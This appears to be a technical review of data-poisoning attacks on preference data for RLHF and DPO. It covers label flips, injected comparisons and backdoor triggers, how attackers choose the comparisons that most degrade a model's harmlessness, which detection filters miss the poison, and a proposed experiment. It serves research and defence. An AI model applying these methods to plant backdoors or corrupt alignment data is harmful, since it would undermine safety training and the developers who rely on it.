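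It is less clear whether the method beats simply flipping fewer labels. On HH-RLHF, cutting flips by 30% halved the attack's effect on Phi-3.5-mini, and the effect on Llama-2-13B fell by about the same proportion as the number of flips. Kusaka and colleagues did not run RLHFPoison at the lower flip rates, which would have been the natural comparison. The results for the two Llama models on HH-RLHF are also noisy, with standard errors of 36 and 55 percentage points for the original attack. Kusaka and colleagues do not explain why the attack with fewer flips lengthened Llama-2-13B's responses more than the original attack did on PKU-SafeRLHF.

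Even the attacks that use fewer flips are large, changing roughly 3,200 to 3,400 labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and 5,600 to 6,400 in HH-RLHF. But this is approximately how many flips it takes to reproduce the specific reward model that RLHFPoison would have produced. An attacker who only wants longer responses could accept any reward model that favours length, and some of those may require far fewer flips.

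### Choosing whole labels

Yang and colleagues studied the corresponding problem for DPO, with whole flips from the start. In their simplified model, each flip shifts the gradient of the loss by a fixed vector $\beta v_i$. The attacker chooses target weights $\theta^\dagger$ and computes $g^\dagger$, the gradient of the honest loss at those weights. Honest training would move away from the target because this gradient is not zero there. The attacker therefore needs a set of flips $F$ that cancels it:

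$$\sum_{i\in F}\beta v_i = -g^\dagger.$$

This condition is much like the one in the linear program, except that each comparison is now either in the set or out of it. Finding the smallest set resembles searching a price list for the fewest items that add up to an exact total. Fifty comparisons have about $10^{15}$ possible subsets, and the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. Huang and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with leaderboard votes. They treated each vote's weight as continuous to find a promising set to delete, then recomputed the rankings to check it.

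An attacker choosing among the vectors looks only at their directions and lengths, because the vectors don't contain margins or agreement rates. Strong preferences matter through $g^\dagger$, the gradient that the attacker has to cancel. A label adds almost its full $\beta v_i$ to this gradient if the target model confidently contradicts it, and almost nothing if the model confidently predicts it. Suppose $n$ unanimous comparisons share the same feature difference, and the attacker wants a model that gives the honest choice a probability of only $q$. If no other data or penalty affects that prediction, the attacker needs $n(1-q)$ flips, as in the single-pair case. Confidently reversing a large consensus requires a small $q$, so the attacker has to flip nearly every honest label.

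Yang and colleagues also proved a minimum that requires no search. They scale the features so that no response's feature vector is longer than 1. The difference between two such vectors is at most 2 long, so one flip can shift the gradient by at most $2\beta$, and

$$|F| \ge \frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}.$$

In the example of $n$ identical comparisons, this bound equals $n(1-q)\lVert v\rVert/2$. It is exact if the two responses' features are as far apart as possible, but if they are only 0.2 apart, it gives a tenth of the flips actually needed. The number of flips also depends on the directions of the vectors. Suppose the target gradient is ten times as long as the shift from one flip. Ten flips can cancel it if their vectors all point the same way, but if the vectors are at right angles to one another, it takes at least 100. An attack therefore needs the fewest flips when the responses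 in many comparisons differ in the way the attacker cares about.

Yang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could find a suitable set of flips. They chose some flips at random, added up their vectors to create a target, and then searched for the flips they had planted. One search used lattice methods, which look for the nearest point in a regular grid. On synthetic data with 20 comparisons and 5 planted flips, it found nearly all of them when its penalty on flips was small, but missed many when the penalty was large. A faster search repeatedly picked the comparison whose vector best matched what remained of the target. Their theorem guaranteed that this search would succeed with up to 3 planted flips among 200 synthetic comparisons. It found them all in those tests, and its accuracy fell only gradually as they planted more.

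To test the methods on real text, they computed features for 20,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and ran the searches on small subsets. With 7 planted flips among 50 comparisons, both methods found all seven. With 10 among 401, the faster search made more mistakes on a random subset than on one whose vectors pointed in more varied directions. Similar vectors make planted flips hard to identify, but an attacker doesn't need to find a particular set of flips, because any set that reaches the target will work.

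Yang and colleagues also retrained the model on the flipped labels. On their measure, the attacked model's response probabilities differed from the clean model's by 0.224 and from the target's by only about 0.012. The small distance from the target is weaker evidence than it looks, because it changed little even when the search picked the wrong flips. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small training sets.

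These experiments do not show whether an attacker could steer a model towards harmful behaviour with only a few flips. Seven flips among 50 comparisons is 14% of the labels, and every target had a solution because Yang and colleagues had built it from existing flips. They did not test a target chosen for harmful behaviour, which might need far more flips or be impossible to reach with the comparisons in the data.

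### Adding comparisons instead

An attacker who can inject comparisons is not limited to the feature differences already in the data. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many added comparisons would bring a trained model within a set distance of a target. Their attacker can write a pair of responses with any feature difference, and the attacks they construct consist of many copies of one comparison.

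In their analysis of RLHF, an added comparison pushes the reward model towards the target by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{x}{1+e^x},$$

where $x$ is the margin that the target reward model would give that comparison. The push is greatest at a margin of 1.28, where it equals 0.28 and the target model prefers the chosen response 78% of the time. At a larger margin, the target model already predicts the label so well that the record contributes little. The most efficient injected comparison therefore expresses a moderate preference in the target model.

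The number of copies depends on how strongly the existing data oppose the target. If the honest labels already lead to the target, the attacker needs none. To cover every case, Nika and colleagues give an upper bound, which for single responses to a prompt is

$$\frac{\lambda\lVert w^\dagger\rVert^2 + 2N\lVert w^\dagger\rVert}{0.28},$$

rounded up to a whole number. Here $N$ is the number of existing comparisons, $w^\dagger$ holds the target reward model's weights and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. If those weights have length 1 and the dataset is large, the bound comes to about seven added comparisons for every existing one. Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that an attacker needs a number of records that grows in proportion to the dataset. An upper bound cannot show that. It guarantees that so many records are enough, and a better attack might need far fewer.

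Nika and colleagues also give a lower bound for DPO. If we ignore the allowed distance from the target, it is about $3.6\,\lambda D^2 - N$, where $D$ is the distance between the target's weights and the reference model's. The $N$ existing comparisons reduce the bound because they might favour the target. With $\lambda$ at 1 and $D$ at 10, the bound falls to zero once the dataset has about 360 comparisons, so it is uninformative for datasets of the usual size.

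Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack than RLHF as the target moves further from the reference model. But the comparison divides the lower bound for DPO by the upper bound for RLHF, so it also becomes uninformative for large datasets. With no existing data and the same features in both methods, attacking DPO takes $1/\beta^2$ times as much poisoned data by their formulas, which is 100 times as much at a beta of 0.1. This gap arises because the formulas apply the same penalty $\lambda$ to both methods, even though the same change in behaviour requires a change in DPO's weights $1/\beta$ times as large as in the reward model's. Scaling the penalty to match would remove the gap. They ran no experiments, so their conclusion about DPO remains untested.

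### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations depend on the features staying fixed during training. If the features change, two sets of labels with the same sum can produce different models. Kusaka and colleagues point out that several reward models may then fit the data equally well, and the result depends on the starting weights and the training algorithm. They computed the flips from the network's initial features, but their DPO tests trained the whole network. This may be one reason the attack with fewer flips lost some of its effect on HH-RLHF. Changing features may also cause flips chosen with Yang and colleagues' equation to miss their target in a neural network.

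The attacker also needs to know the full dataset and be able to flip any label in it. A hired annotator might handle only a few hundred comparisons. The linear program would then have thousands of feature equations and a few hundred unknowns, so most targets would have no exact solution. In their paper on defences, Yang and colleagues note that the size of a flip's push is the same whichever response won. An attacker who knows the prompts, responses and features could therefore rank comparisons by the size of their push before anyone labels them. But choosing a combination that reaches a given target also requires everyone else's labels, and the combination will miss the target if the developer later filters the data or adds more.

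Finally, the theory assumes that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss. Replacing an attack with an equivalent one that uses fewer flips does not depend heavily on this assumption. With fixed features, the labels affect the gradient at each step only through a feature-weighted sum, which is the same for both attacks, so training follows the same path under either one if each step uses the whole dataset. In practice, developers train on small batches, and the two paths drift apart because the flips fall in different batches.

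Stopping early is a bigger problem for an attacker who chooses a target directly, since training may end before the model reaches it. Jian and Yang derived a condition under which injected data reverse a preference after a limited number of steps. The reversal depends on how closely the poisoned data's initial gradient aligns with the change the attacker wants. The benefit of that alignment grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the error in the estimate grows with the square of that number, so the condition is most useful for short training runs.

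Even at the exact minimum, flips seldom cancel the target gradient completely, because a label can't be partly flipped. Yang and colleagues proved that the distance between the trained weights and the target is then at most the length of the leftover gradient divided by the loss's minimum curvature. The loss curves little where preferences are nearly unanimous, so the attacker controls those margins less precisely. On a pair with 100 labels, an error of half a flip moves the margin by 0.02 if the labels are evenly split, but by about 0.4 if 99% of them agree.

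## Do attackers do better by choosing strongly held preferences?

Flipping a single label moves a near-unanimous margin a long way, which favors targeting strongly held preferences, but it hardly changes what the model does on that pair, and honest labels on similar pairs absorb much of the shift. A direct test is to alter the same number of comparisons in two copies of a dataset, choosing those with the largest margins in one copy and random ones in the other, and see which trained model is worse. Two groups of researchers ran this test on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and got different answers. That dataset has one label per comparison, so "strongly held" can only mean a large margin here.

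### An uneven effect on a reward model

Rando and Tramèr tested this alongside their backdoor attack. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on clean data and ranked the comparisons by how far it scored the harmless response above the harmful one. Then they poisoned the highest-ranked comparisons by adding the trigger and reversing the label, as before. In another variant, they poisoned only conversations about murder. The table shows the share of test pairs on which the poisoned reward model still scored the safer response higher when the trigger was present, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

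| Share poisoned | Random choice | Largest margins | One topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% | 36.3% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 29.1% | 28.2% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 26.9% | – |

Rando and Tramèr conclude that choosing the largest margins gives results very close to choosing at random. That is fair for the table as a whole, but some of the differences are large. Random choice did better by 6.6 points at 0.5% poison, and the largest margins did better by 9.2 points at 3%. With about 2,200 test pairs, the sampling error in each figure is only about one point, so chance in the test set can't explain either difference, though chance in training might. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained with 3% random poison scored 29.5%, almost the same as the smaller model with 3% selected poison. The smaller model's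 38.2% with random poison may therefore have been an unusually weak result.

Accuracy also has a floor of about 27%, because the clean reward model is right on 73% of pairs and a model that reversed all its preferences would be right only on the rest. Random poisoning at a 5% rate already brings accuracy within about a point of that floor, so no selection rule could do much better. An advantage could show only at the three lowest rates, and the results at those rates are inconsistent. Accuracy also records only which response scored higher, so it would miss a selection rule that strengthened the false preference without reversing more pairs.

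Rando and Tramèr found that, in the full RLHF process, a narrow attack could succeed with 3% of the data poisoned, below the 5% that the universal backdoor needed. They poisoned the most harmful conversations about murder, and the backdoor worked on that topic but generalised poorly to others. This shows that concentrating on one topic helps the attacker. It is little evidence about the effect of margins, because the attack selected conversations by both topic and harmfulness.

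### A large gain under DPO

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues tried the same idea on DPO in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025). They used all 42,537 comparisons in the harmlessness data and three models with about 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma). For each model, they first ran DPO on the clean data, computed the margin of every comparison under the trained model, and selected the comparisons with the largest margins. They reversed the labels of these comparisons, and in the backdoor version of the attack they also added a trigger to the prompts. They then ran DPO on the altered data with beta at 0.1, training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

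GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the trained models' replies to 200 test prompts, from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance with a harmful request. A clean reward model also measured how much worse the replies became when the trigger was present.

When attackers poisoned 0.5% of the data, about 212 comparisons, Llama 2's average harmfulness rating after five passes over the data was 3.42 if they selected the comparisons by margin and 2.26 if they chose them at random. Attackers choosing at random had to poison 4% of the data to reach 3.43. With 0.1% poisoned, about 43 comparisons, selecting by margin didn't raise the rating, which was 2.28 compared with 2.30 for random choice.

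The clean reward model's measurements, again after five passes, cover all three models. Higher figures mean a stronger backdoor.

| Share poisoned | Llama 2, random | Llama 2, selected | Mistral, random | Mistral, selected | Gemma, random | Gemma, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.08 | – | – |
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 2.46 | 0.14 | 1.62 | −0.12 | 2.49 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 2.95 | 0.58 | 4.57 | 1.80 | 5.00 |
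| 4% | 3.02 | 5.55 | 3.01 | 6.22 | 5.25 | 5.98 |
| 5% | 4.26 | 5.80 | 3.57 | 6.85 | 6.27 | 7.23 |

Choosing strongly held preferences made the attack more effective in every test that manipulated at least 0.5% of the data. Pathmanathan and colleagues emphasise that manipulating a well-chosen 0.5% is as effective as manipulating 4% or 5% at random. That holds for GPT-4's ratings of Llama 2, but on the reward model's measure the well-chosen 0.5% had a smaller effect than a random 4% in all three models, and less than half the effect in Gemma. A fourfold reduction in data is better supported, since 1% selected by margin roughly matched 4% chosen at random in Llama 2 and Gemma and clearly beat it in Mistral.

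The gain at 0.5% also depended on long training. After two passes, Llama 2's harmfulness rating was 2.09 with selection and 1.99 without, and Mistral showed no gain. Only Gemma had a strong backdoor by then. Developers often stop after one or two passes, so the five-pass figures may exaggerate what an attacker would achieve. None of these figures has an error bar, and random poisoning gave Llama 2 a lower harmfulness rating at 5% than at 4%, which suggests noise of at least half a point.

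Plain flips were much weaker. On Mistral, flipping the 25% of labels selected by margin (roughly 10,600) had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random (roughly 21,300). Flipping half the labels at random leaves no information about which responses people prefer, so flipping the selected quarter did about as much harm as erasing all the annotators' judgments. This shows that the useful signal is spread very unevenly across comparisons, but an attacker who controls a quarter of all labels hardly needs a selection rule. Only attackers who can edit prompts get the large reduction in corrupted data seen at 0.5%.

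### One name for two quantities

Pathmanathan and colleagues confusingly use the name "DPO score" for two quantities that rank comparisons in opposite orders. The first is $\sigma(-m)$, the weight that a comparison with margin $m$ has in the gradient of the DPO loss. The second is the margin $m$ itself, which they use to rank the comparisons. A comparison with a margin of 4.60 has a weight of 0.01, while one with a margin of 0 has a weight of 0.5, so choosing the largest weights would have meant choosing the comparisons that the clean model gets most wrong.

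The paper's formula ranks comparisons by their margin $m$, the only quantity that fits its remark that the attack maximises error relative to the clean model. Choosing large margins also makes sense because reversing a label changes the comparison's weight to $\sigma(m)$, which is largest for the largest margins. The experiment therefore tests strongly held preferences, even though its stated motive, to find the comparisons that most influence honest training, would lead to selecting the smallest margins.

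### What else a large margin selects

The margin can explain only part of a fourfold saving. A poisoned comparison with a trigger works like an added label that contradicts the honest data, and it pushes the model with strength $\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin. This strength is 0.5 when the model is undecided and never exceeds 1, so even a large margin can at most double it. Every margin is zero at the start of DPO, so the selected comparisons don't have this advantage until the model has learned the honest preferences.

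Plain label flips don't get even this benefit in Yang and colleagues' simplified DPO model, because the size of a flip's effect doesn't depend on the margin. Something else about the selected comparisons probably mattered.

One possible reason attackers do better with strongly held preferences is that the original labels are more accurate. Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model ranked 27% of test pairs differently from the annotator. In some of these, the annotator presumably marked the more harmful response as better, by mistake or for an unrelated reason. Reversing such a label and attaching a trigger trains the model to be safer when the trigger is present. If all 27% worked against the attacker, a random sample would have only 46% of its potential net effect. Selecting pairs by margin removes most of these comparisons, which could double the effect by itself. But an attacker could get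 the same benefit by reading each pair and poisoning only those where the annotator chose the safer response, without measuring how strongly anyone preferred it.

Response length is another possible explanation. DPO's margin sums log-probability ratios over every word or word fragment in a response, so long responses can have large margins. They may also produce large gradients. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison's gradient has a size as well as a direction, but they left size out of the ranking because computing it would have required the full gradient. The comparisons they selected may simply have contained more text for the model to learn from. This effect would be weaker in Rando and Tramèr's test because a reward model gives each response a single score instead of summing over its words.

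Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried ranking comparisons by how closely their gradients matched the average gradient, which beat random choice but did worse than ranking by margin. When they took the 5% of comparisons with the largest margins in Mistral and narrowed these to 0.5% by gradient, the backdoor's strength after five passes fell from 1.62 to 0.55. These results do not clearly separate the effect of margins from that of gradients, because honest comparisons with large margins have almost no gradient left in a trained model, so ranking by gradient tends to favour smaller margins. Spreading the selected comparisons evenly across three or ten topic clusters changed little, which makes it less likely that the gain came from the selection happening to concentrate on one subject.

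Margins were also a poor guide to what people agree on. If the largest margins marked people's firmest preferences, different models should rank roughly the same comparisons highest. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, or about 47 comparisons, where chance would give about one, but Llama 2 shared almost none with either. Each model had also trained on the comparisons it ranked, so some large margins may reflect memorised labels. The attack exploited what a particular model had learned with confidence, and an attacker who knew only where annotators were nearly unanimous might choose quite different targets.

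### Why the two tests could disagree

Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF's two stages protect it from selected poison, because the attacker corrupts a reward model and PPO must then pass the damage to the language model. This can't be the whole explanation, because Rando and Tramèr saw no consistent gain from selection in the reward model before PPO began, even though reward models train on the same logistic loss as DPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that PPO and DPO suffered about equally when 10% of the data was poisoned at random, so DPO isn't simply more fragile.

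The different outcome measures are a more likely cause. Rando and Tramèr counted reversed rankings, which saturate early, while Pathmanathan and colleagues measured the harmfulness of the generated text, which can keep rising after every ranking has reversed. The number of passes and the way each method computes margins could also have contributed. Neither pair of results isolates the effect of a strong preference, and the triggers make both harder to interpret. A trigger gives the poisoned comparisons a feature that no honest comparison shares, so few honest labels counteract the false ones, however many people agree about the original pair.

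Later attacks don't resolve the disagreement because they choose comparisons on other grounds. Yang and colleagues tested their defences against an attacker who flips the 48,000 of 160,000 comparisons whose responses differ most in their features. Jian and Yang ranked their altered images by expected influence on the target. They prove that, for a fixed number of examples, the average influence score determines, to a first approximation, how far the target's margin drops.

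### Choosing comparisons by closeness to a target

The most efficient label-only attack on a language reward model in this literature, by Wu and colleagues, also doesn't use the margin. To promote a response, they flip the labels of comparisons whose losing response resembles it, and to demote one, they flip those whose winning response resembles it. They measure resemblance either by the text's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, or by how close the two responses' scores are under a clean reward model.

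The experiment used a LLaMA-7B reward model and PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, a dataset of about 30,000 safety comparisons. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or around 90, was enough for a success rate of nearly 100% in both promotion and demotion. Promotion succeeds if the target scores at least as high as another response from the data. The target was the lowest-scoring response in the data for promotion and the highest-scoring one for demotion. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs hardly changed.

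Wu and colleagues attribute the result mainly to repetition. The dataset draws on a limited set of prompts and responses, so the same response often appears in many comparisons, and the attacker can flip all or most of the labels that involve it. Little or no correct evidence then remains to keep that response's score low. Flipping the labels on a pair that has very few of them works the same way. If each response appeared only once, the attacker would have to rely on similar responses and would probably need more flips.

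The flipped preferences may still have been strong. The lowest-scoring response in the dataset and responses similar to it presumably lose most of their comparisons by wide margins. But the selection rule uses only one response in each pair, and the margin also depends on the winner. On the safety data, selecting by score and selecting by content worked about equally well. In the other domains, where Wu and colleagues ran each experiment five times, selecting by content worked somewhat better for product recommendations and two of three simulated robot tasks, while results for Atari games were mixed. If extreme scores were what made a comparison a good target, selecting by score should have done better more consistently.

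The attack also affected the language model. Wu and colleagues randomly picked a response that the trained model chose less than 1% of the time without an attack, and ran RLHF using the poisoned reward model. The language model then chose that response 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped, 93.5% with 3% and 99% with 5%. These rates concern one response to a prompt, a far narrower goal than general harmfulness. Each language-model experiment was run only once because of the computing required.

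Few annotators would need to cooperate. The larger collection behind this dataset has about 330,000 question-answer pairs from 70 annotators, so an average annotator handles 1.4% of the data, nearly five times the share that the attack needed. A dishonest annotator would have difficulty getting the comparisons that contain the target, because the developer decides who labels them.

### Upsets and near-ties on a leaderboard

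Researchers can identify exactly which Chatbot Arena votes matter most, because each language model has its own score and refitting takes seconds. Huang and colleagues changed the top-ranked model by deleting two votes, about 0.003% of the total. In both, a stronger model had lost to a much weaker one. One user had asked how to package Python code and preferred an answer from Vicuna-13B that broke off before the end. The other had asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV and preferred a list of general AI projects from StripedHyena-Nous-7B. GPT-5.1 judged the stronger model's answer clearly better both times.

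The paper is inconsistent about which version of GPT-4 gained. The records of the two votes show GPT-4-0125-preview losing, so deleting those votes would move it above GPT-4-1106-preview, but part of the main text reverses the names.

Huang and colleagues' further tests suggest that the leaderboard was fragile because the top models were nearly tied, even though the deleted votes went against what looks like a strongly held preference. When they removed every vote involving the second-placed model, which left the leader's closest rival further behind, it took 38 deletions to change the leader. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, it took 63. The one-sided matches against weak opponents were still in the data in both tests. The same method changed the top team in results from all seasons of NBA basketball by deleting 17 of 109,892 games, and there too the leading scores were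 close.

Lower in the rankings, votes between closely ranked models could also be decisive. Deleting one vote from a match between the 10th- and 11th-place models swapped their positions, and deleting another, between two models ranked next to each other, changed the top 20. Deleting such a vote can be as useful as deleting an upset. Removing a loss to a very weak opponent removes a push of nearly 1 on one model's score. Removing an even match between two rivals removes a push of only 0.5, but it acts on both scores in opposite directions, so the gap between them changes by about the same amount.

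An attacker who flips votes does better by targeting a direct match between the two rivals. A flip has a push of 1 whatever the expected result, and in a direct match it raises one rival and lowers the other. If both have similar numbers of votes, this moves the gap between them about twice as far as flipping one rival's match against a third model. The best label to flip on a leaderboard is therefore usually from a match between close rivals, and one-sided matches are mainly useful to attackers who can add or delete votes.

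### An experiment that would isolate strength

A decisive experiment would change only the strength of the altered preferences. It should vary the agreement rate and the margin separately, using comparisons for which both are known. Researchers could collect 50 to 100 labels on each of several thousand pairs, or simulate annotators whose true preferences they control. They would then form four groups, one for each combination of high or low agreement and large or small margin. They should compute each margin by averaging over several models that never trained on that pair, so that memorisation does not distort it.

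Every group would receive the same number of flips, and the pairs would have to match on the other properties that could make a flip effective:

- topic, and the number of similar comparisons elsewhere in the data
- the length of both responses and the difference between them
- the size of the gradient change from a flip, and how closely its direction matches the attacker's goal
- whether the original label agrees with the majority
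- how likely the starting model is to produce each response

In a large language model, the gradient change varies during training, so researchers would have to measure it at several points. Some pairs may have no perfect match, because long responses tend to have both larger margins and larger gradients. Researchers could discard those pairs before making any flips.

The experiment should also control for honest labeling mistakes across groups. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences (2025)* models noise in labels that mark which of two preferences is stronger, with errors more likely when the two are about equally strong. If ordinary annotation errors follow a similar pattern, strong preferences start with fewer dissenting labels than weak ones. This difference might be part of what makes strong preferences vulnerable, so the experiment should run once with realistic noise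 and once with equal noise across the groups.

The main version of the experiment should use plain flips, since a trigger changes the prompt and removes most of the opposition from honest labels. A backdoor version could then use the same pairs. Both should train a reward model and a DPO model from the same starting weights, then run RLHF with the reward model. Useful doses would range from about 0.1% to 5%, with unaltered data and random flips as controls. A softening version could flip 5 of 50 labels on each chosen pair, which lowers the agreement rate without changing the majority.

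Researchers would need several outcome measures, because theory predicts that margins and behaviour will respond differently. They should record margins on both the altered pairs and similar unaltered ones, the harmfulness of generated replies, and preferences between responses that nobody compared, such as the refusal and the half instructions. They would also need repeated runs. If a measure has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups with 80% power takes about 16 runs per group.

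The result would distinguish between the explanations for Pathmanathan and colleagues' gain. If large-margin pairs still did more damage than matched small-margin pairs, the strength of the model's preference would itself matter. If the gain vanished once every group contained only correctly labelled pairs, selecting by margin would have worked by avoiding bad labels. If agreement made a difference at equal margins, an attacker could find good targets by asking people, without training a model.

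## Can flipped or softened strong preferences be detected?

A flipped label should be easiest to find where nearly everyone agrees. If a model gives the refusal a 99% chance of being preferred to the instructions, the loss is 4.6 when the label favors the instructions and 0.01 when it favors the refusal. On a pair the model rates 50/50, the loss is 0.69 either way, so it can't distinguish a flipped label from an unaltered one. The flips that move a margin furthest are therefore also the easiest to detect, at least with a model that has learned the original preference.

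### Fifty false labels among ten thousand

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons between a refusal and harmful instructions, and honest annotators choose the refusal in 99% of them. An attacker flips 50 of the labels favoring refusal. The data now contain 150 labels favoring the instructions, 100 honest and 50 false. A developer who deletes all 150 removes every false label and loses about 1% of the honest ones. The same 50 flips are much harder to detect where people agree less.

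| Honest agreement rate | Honest dissenting labels | Share of dissenting labels that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 33% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 75% | 2,500 | 2.0% |
| 60% | 4,000 | 1.2% |

Even at 99% agreement, deleting all the dissent has drawbacks. Some of the 100 honest dissenters may hold a considered minority view, for instance that a model should answer a chemist's question, and deletion removes that view from the data. It also makes the data unanimous, so no finite margin fits. The attack had lowered the fitted margin only from 4.60 to 4.18, so by that measure the cleaning distorts the data more than the attack did. Unanimous data are more sensitive to the next false label, because a flip moves the margin most when few other labels dissent.

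A developer who knew the honest rate of dissent could make a gentler repair by deleting only enough dissenting labels to restore that rate. At a rate of 1%, 10,000 comparisons should contain about 100 dissenting labels, give or take 10, so 150 would be clear evidence of tampering. Deleting 50 of the 150 at random would bring the margin back to 4.59, even though about 33 of the false labels would remain.

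Developers rarely know that rate precisely enough. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which trained annotators and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs. The two groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and gave opposite verdicts on 4.5%. The sampling error on that 4.5% is about 1.4 percentage points, or 140 labels in 10,000 comparisons, which is nearly three times the size of the attack.

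### Filters trained on the poisoned data

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so a developer can't check whether annotators disagree and has to use a model to flag labels that look wrong. That model has usually been trained on the same data, so if it has learned the false preference, it won't flag the false labels as unlikely.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested four filters on their backdoor attacks, with 5% of the comparisons poisoned. The first, which removed the tenth of the data with the highest loss, missed most of the poison, whether they had chosen the comparisons at random, by margin or by gradient. Removing the comparisons with the lowest loss worked better against margin-selected poison, catching about 60% of it, but missed most of the other two kinds. The trigger had probably become such a reliable sign of a reversed label that the model predicted the labels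 of many poisoned comparisons more confidently than those of clean ones.

Catching 60% of the poisoned comparisons would probably not stop the attack. Five percent of this dataset is about 2,130 comparisons, so some 850 poisoned ones would remain, or 2% of the original data. The same attack produced a strong backdoor with only 0.5% of the data poisoned. The developer would also have to guess that the attacker selected comparisons by margin, because otherwise it makes little sense to delete the best-predicted ones.

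The other two filters came from research on image classifiers. Spectral filtering finds the direction in which a model's internal representations of the data vary most, then removes the records that lie furthest along it. Gradient clustering groups records that would change the model's last layer in similar ways and removes the small, isolated groups. Neither separated the poison from the honest data. The only clusters that were mostly poison had one to five records each.

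Wu and colleagues tested defences against plain flips, using their attack that promotes or demotes a chosen response by flipping 0.3% of labels:

- Spectral filtering, applied to the text of each pair, had no significant effect.
- A loss filter trained a first model, removed the comparisons with the highest loss and trained again. It also had no significant effect, although Wu and colleagues told it how many labels the attacker had flipped and let it remove 1.5 times that number.
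- ALIBI, which randomises labels during training and then corrects statistically for the randomness, was entirely ineffective.
- Meta-Sift, which looks for a clean subset through repeated training, was too expensive to run on a language model.

ALIBI worked better on tasks that didn't involve language. When 10% of labels in a product-recommendation dataset were false, ALIBI cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion. It also helped in two of three simulated robot tasks.

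The loss filter probably failed on the language dataset because the same responses recur so often in it. Once the attacker has reversed the consensus about a response, the few remaining honest labels look like errors, so a filter that flags departures from consensus misses the false ones.

### Checking against data the attacker hasn't touched

A trusted reference avoids this problem. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimated how much each training comparison raises a reward model's loss on a small, clean validation set:

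$$\mathcal{I}_i = -\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i.$$

Here $\nabla\ell_i$ is the gradient from comparison $i$, $H$ is the curvature of the training loss and $\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the trusted validation set. A large positive value means that the comparison makes the model worse on the validation set.

One study planted two kinds of false label in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. One test flipped 6.56% of labels to favour longer responses, and the other flipped 4.17% to favour flattering ones. Influence scores found the flipped labels better than GPT-4o or several standard outlier detectors did. In the original data, people judged 47 of 100 flagged comparisons to be mislabelled.

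The method depended on knowing which bias to look for. For each test, Min and colleagues built a validation set that countered the planted bias, using 2,629 concise responses in one and 171 responses free of flattery in the other. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's aim generally can't build such a set. Strongly held preferences may be an exception, since experts could quickly agree on a few hundred refusals of dangerous requests. Nobody has tested whether such a set would expose flips that an attacker had selected to be hard to detect.

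An older form of the idea needs no trusted data. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) ranked the emails in a spam dataset by how much the model's error on each email would grow if that email were left out of training. Inspecting emails in that order repaired the dataset with fewer checks than starting with the highest-loss emails. But when many false labels support one another, leaving out any one of them changes little, so coordinated flips would be harder to find this way.

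Reward models trained elsewhere are another possible reference. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned version and scored its responses with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning. The table gives the average score for the main approaches.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
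|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o as judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Smallest reward gaps, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Committee majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

The judge method flags a comparison when GPT-4o gives the rejected response a higher score. The reward-gap method trains eight reward models on the dataset itself and flags the comparisons with the smallest average margins. The committee method flags a comparison when most of its six public reward models disagree with the label. Removing the comparisons the committee flagged gave the best score on every dataset. Flipping their labels was always worse than removing them, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it gave half the score the model reached with no cleaning.

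This benchmark covers only ordinary noise. Yeh and Li point out that without true labels they can't measure how many bad labels a method finds or how many good ones it discards. Some of the improvement had little to do with false labels, because many of the flagged HelpSteer2 comparisons they inspected had poor prompts, such as just a greeting.

The committee would probably outvote a label that prefers nerve-agent instructions to a refusal, and the attacker could not have influenced the committee's training through this dataset. But the flip would be one of many flagged labels. In Xu and Kankanhalli's results, a strong public reward model confidently disagreed with the annotator on 14% of HH-RLHF test pairs. If a developer flagged that share of the training data, an attack on 0.3% of labels would make up about 2% of the flagged comparisons. Deleting all the flagged comparisons would still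 remove the attack, but it would also replace many annotators' preferences with the committee's.

### Looking inside the reward model

Two recent studies look for signs of data poisoning in a reward model's internal activity. Both use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents this activity with a few active features, many of which people can interpret.

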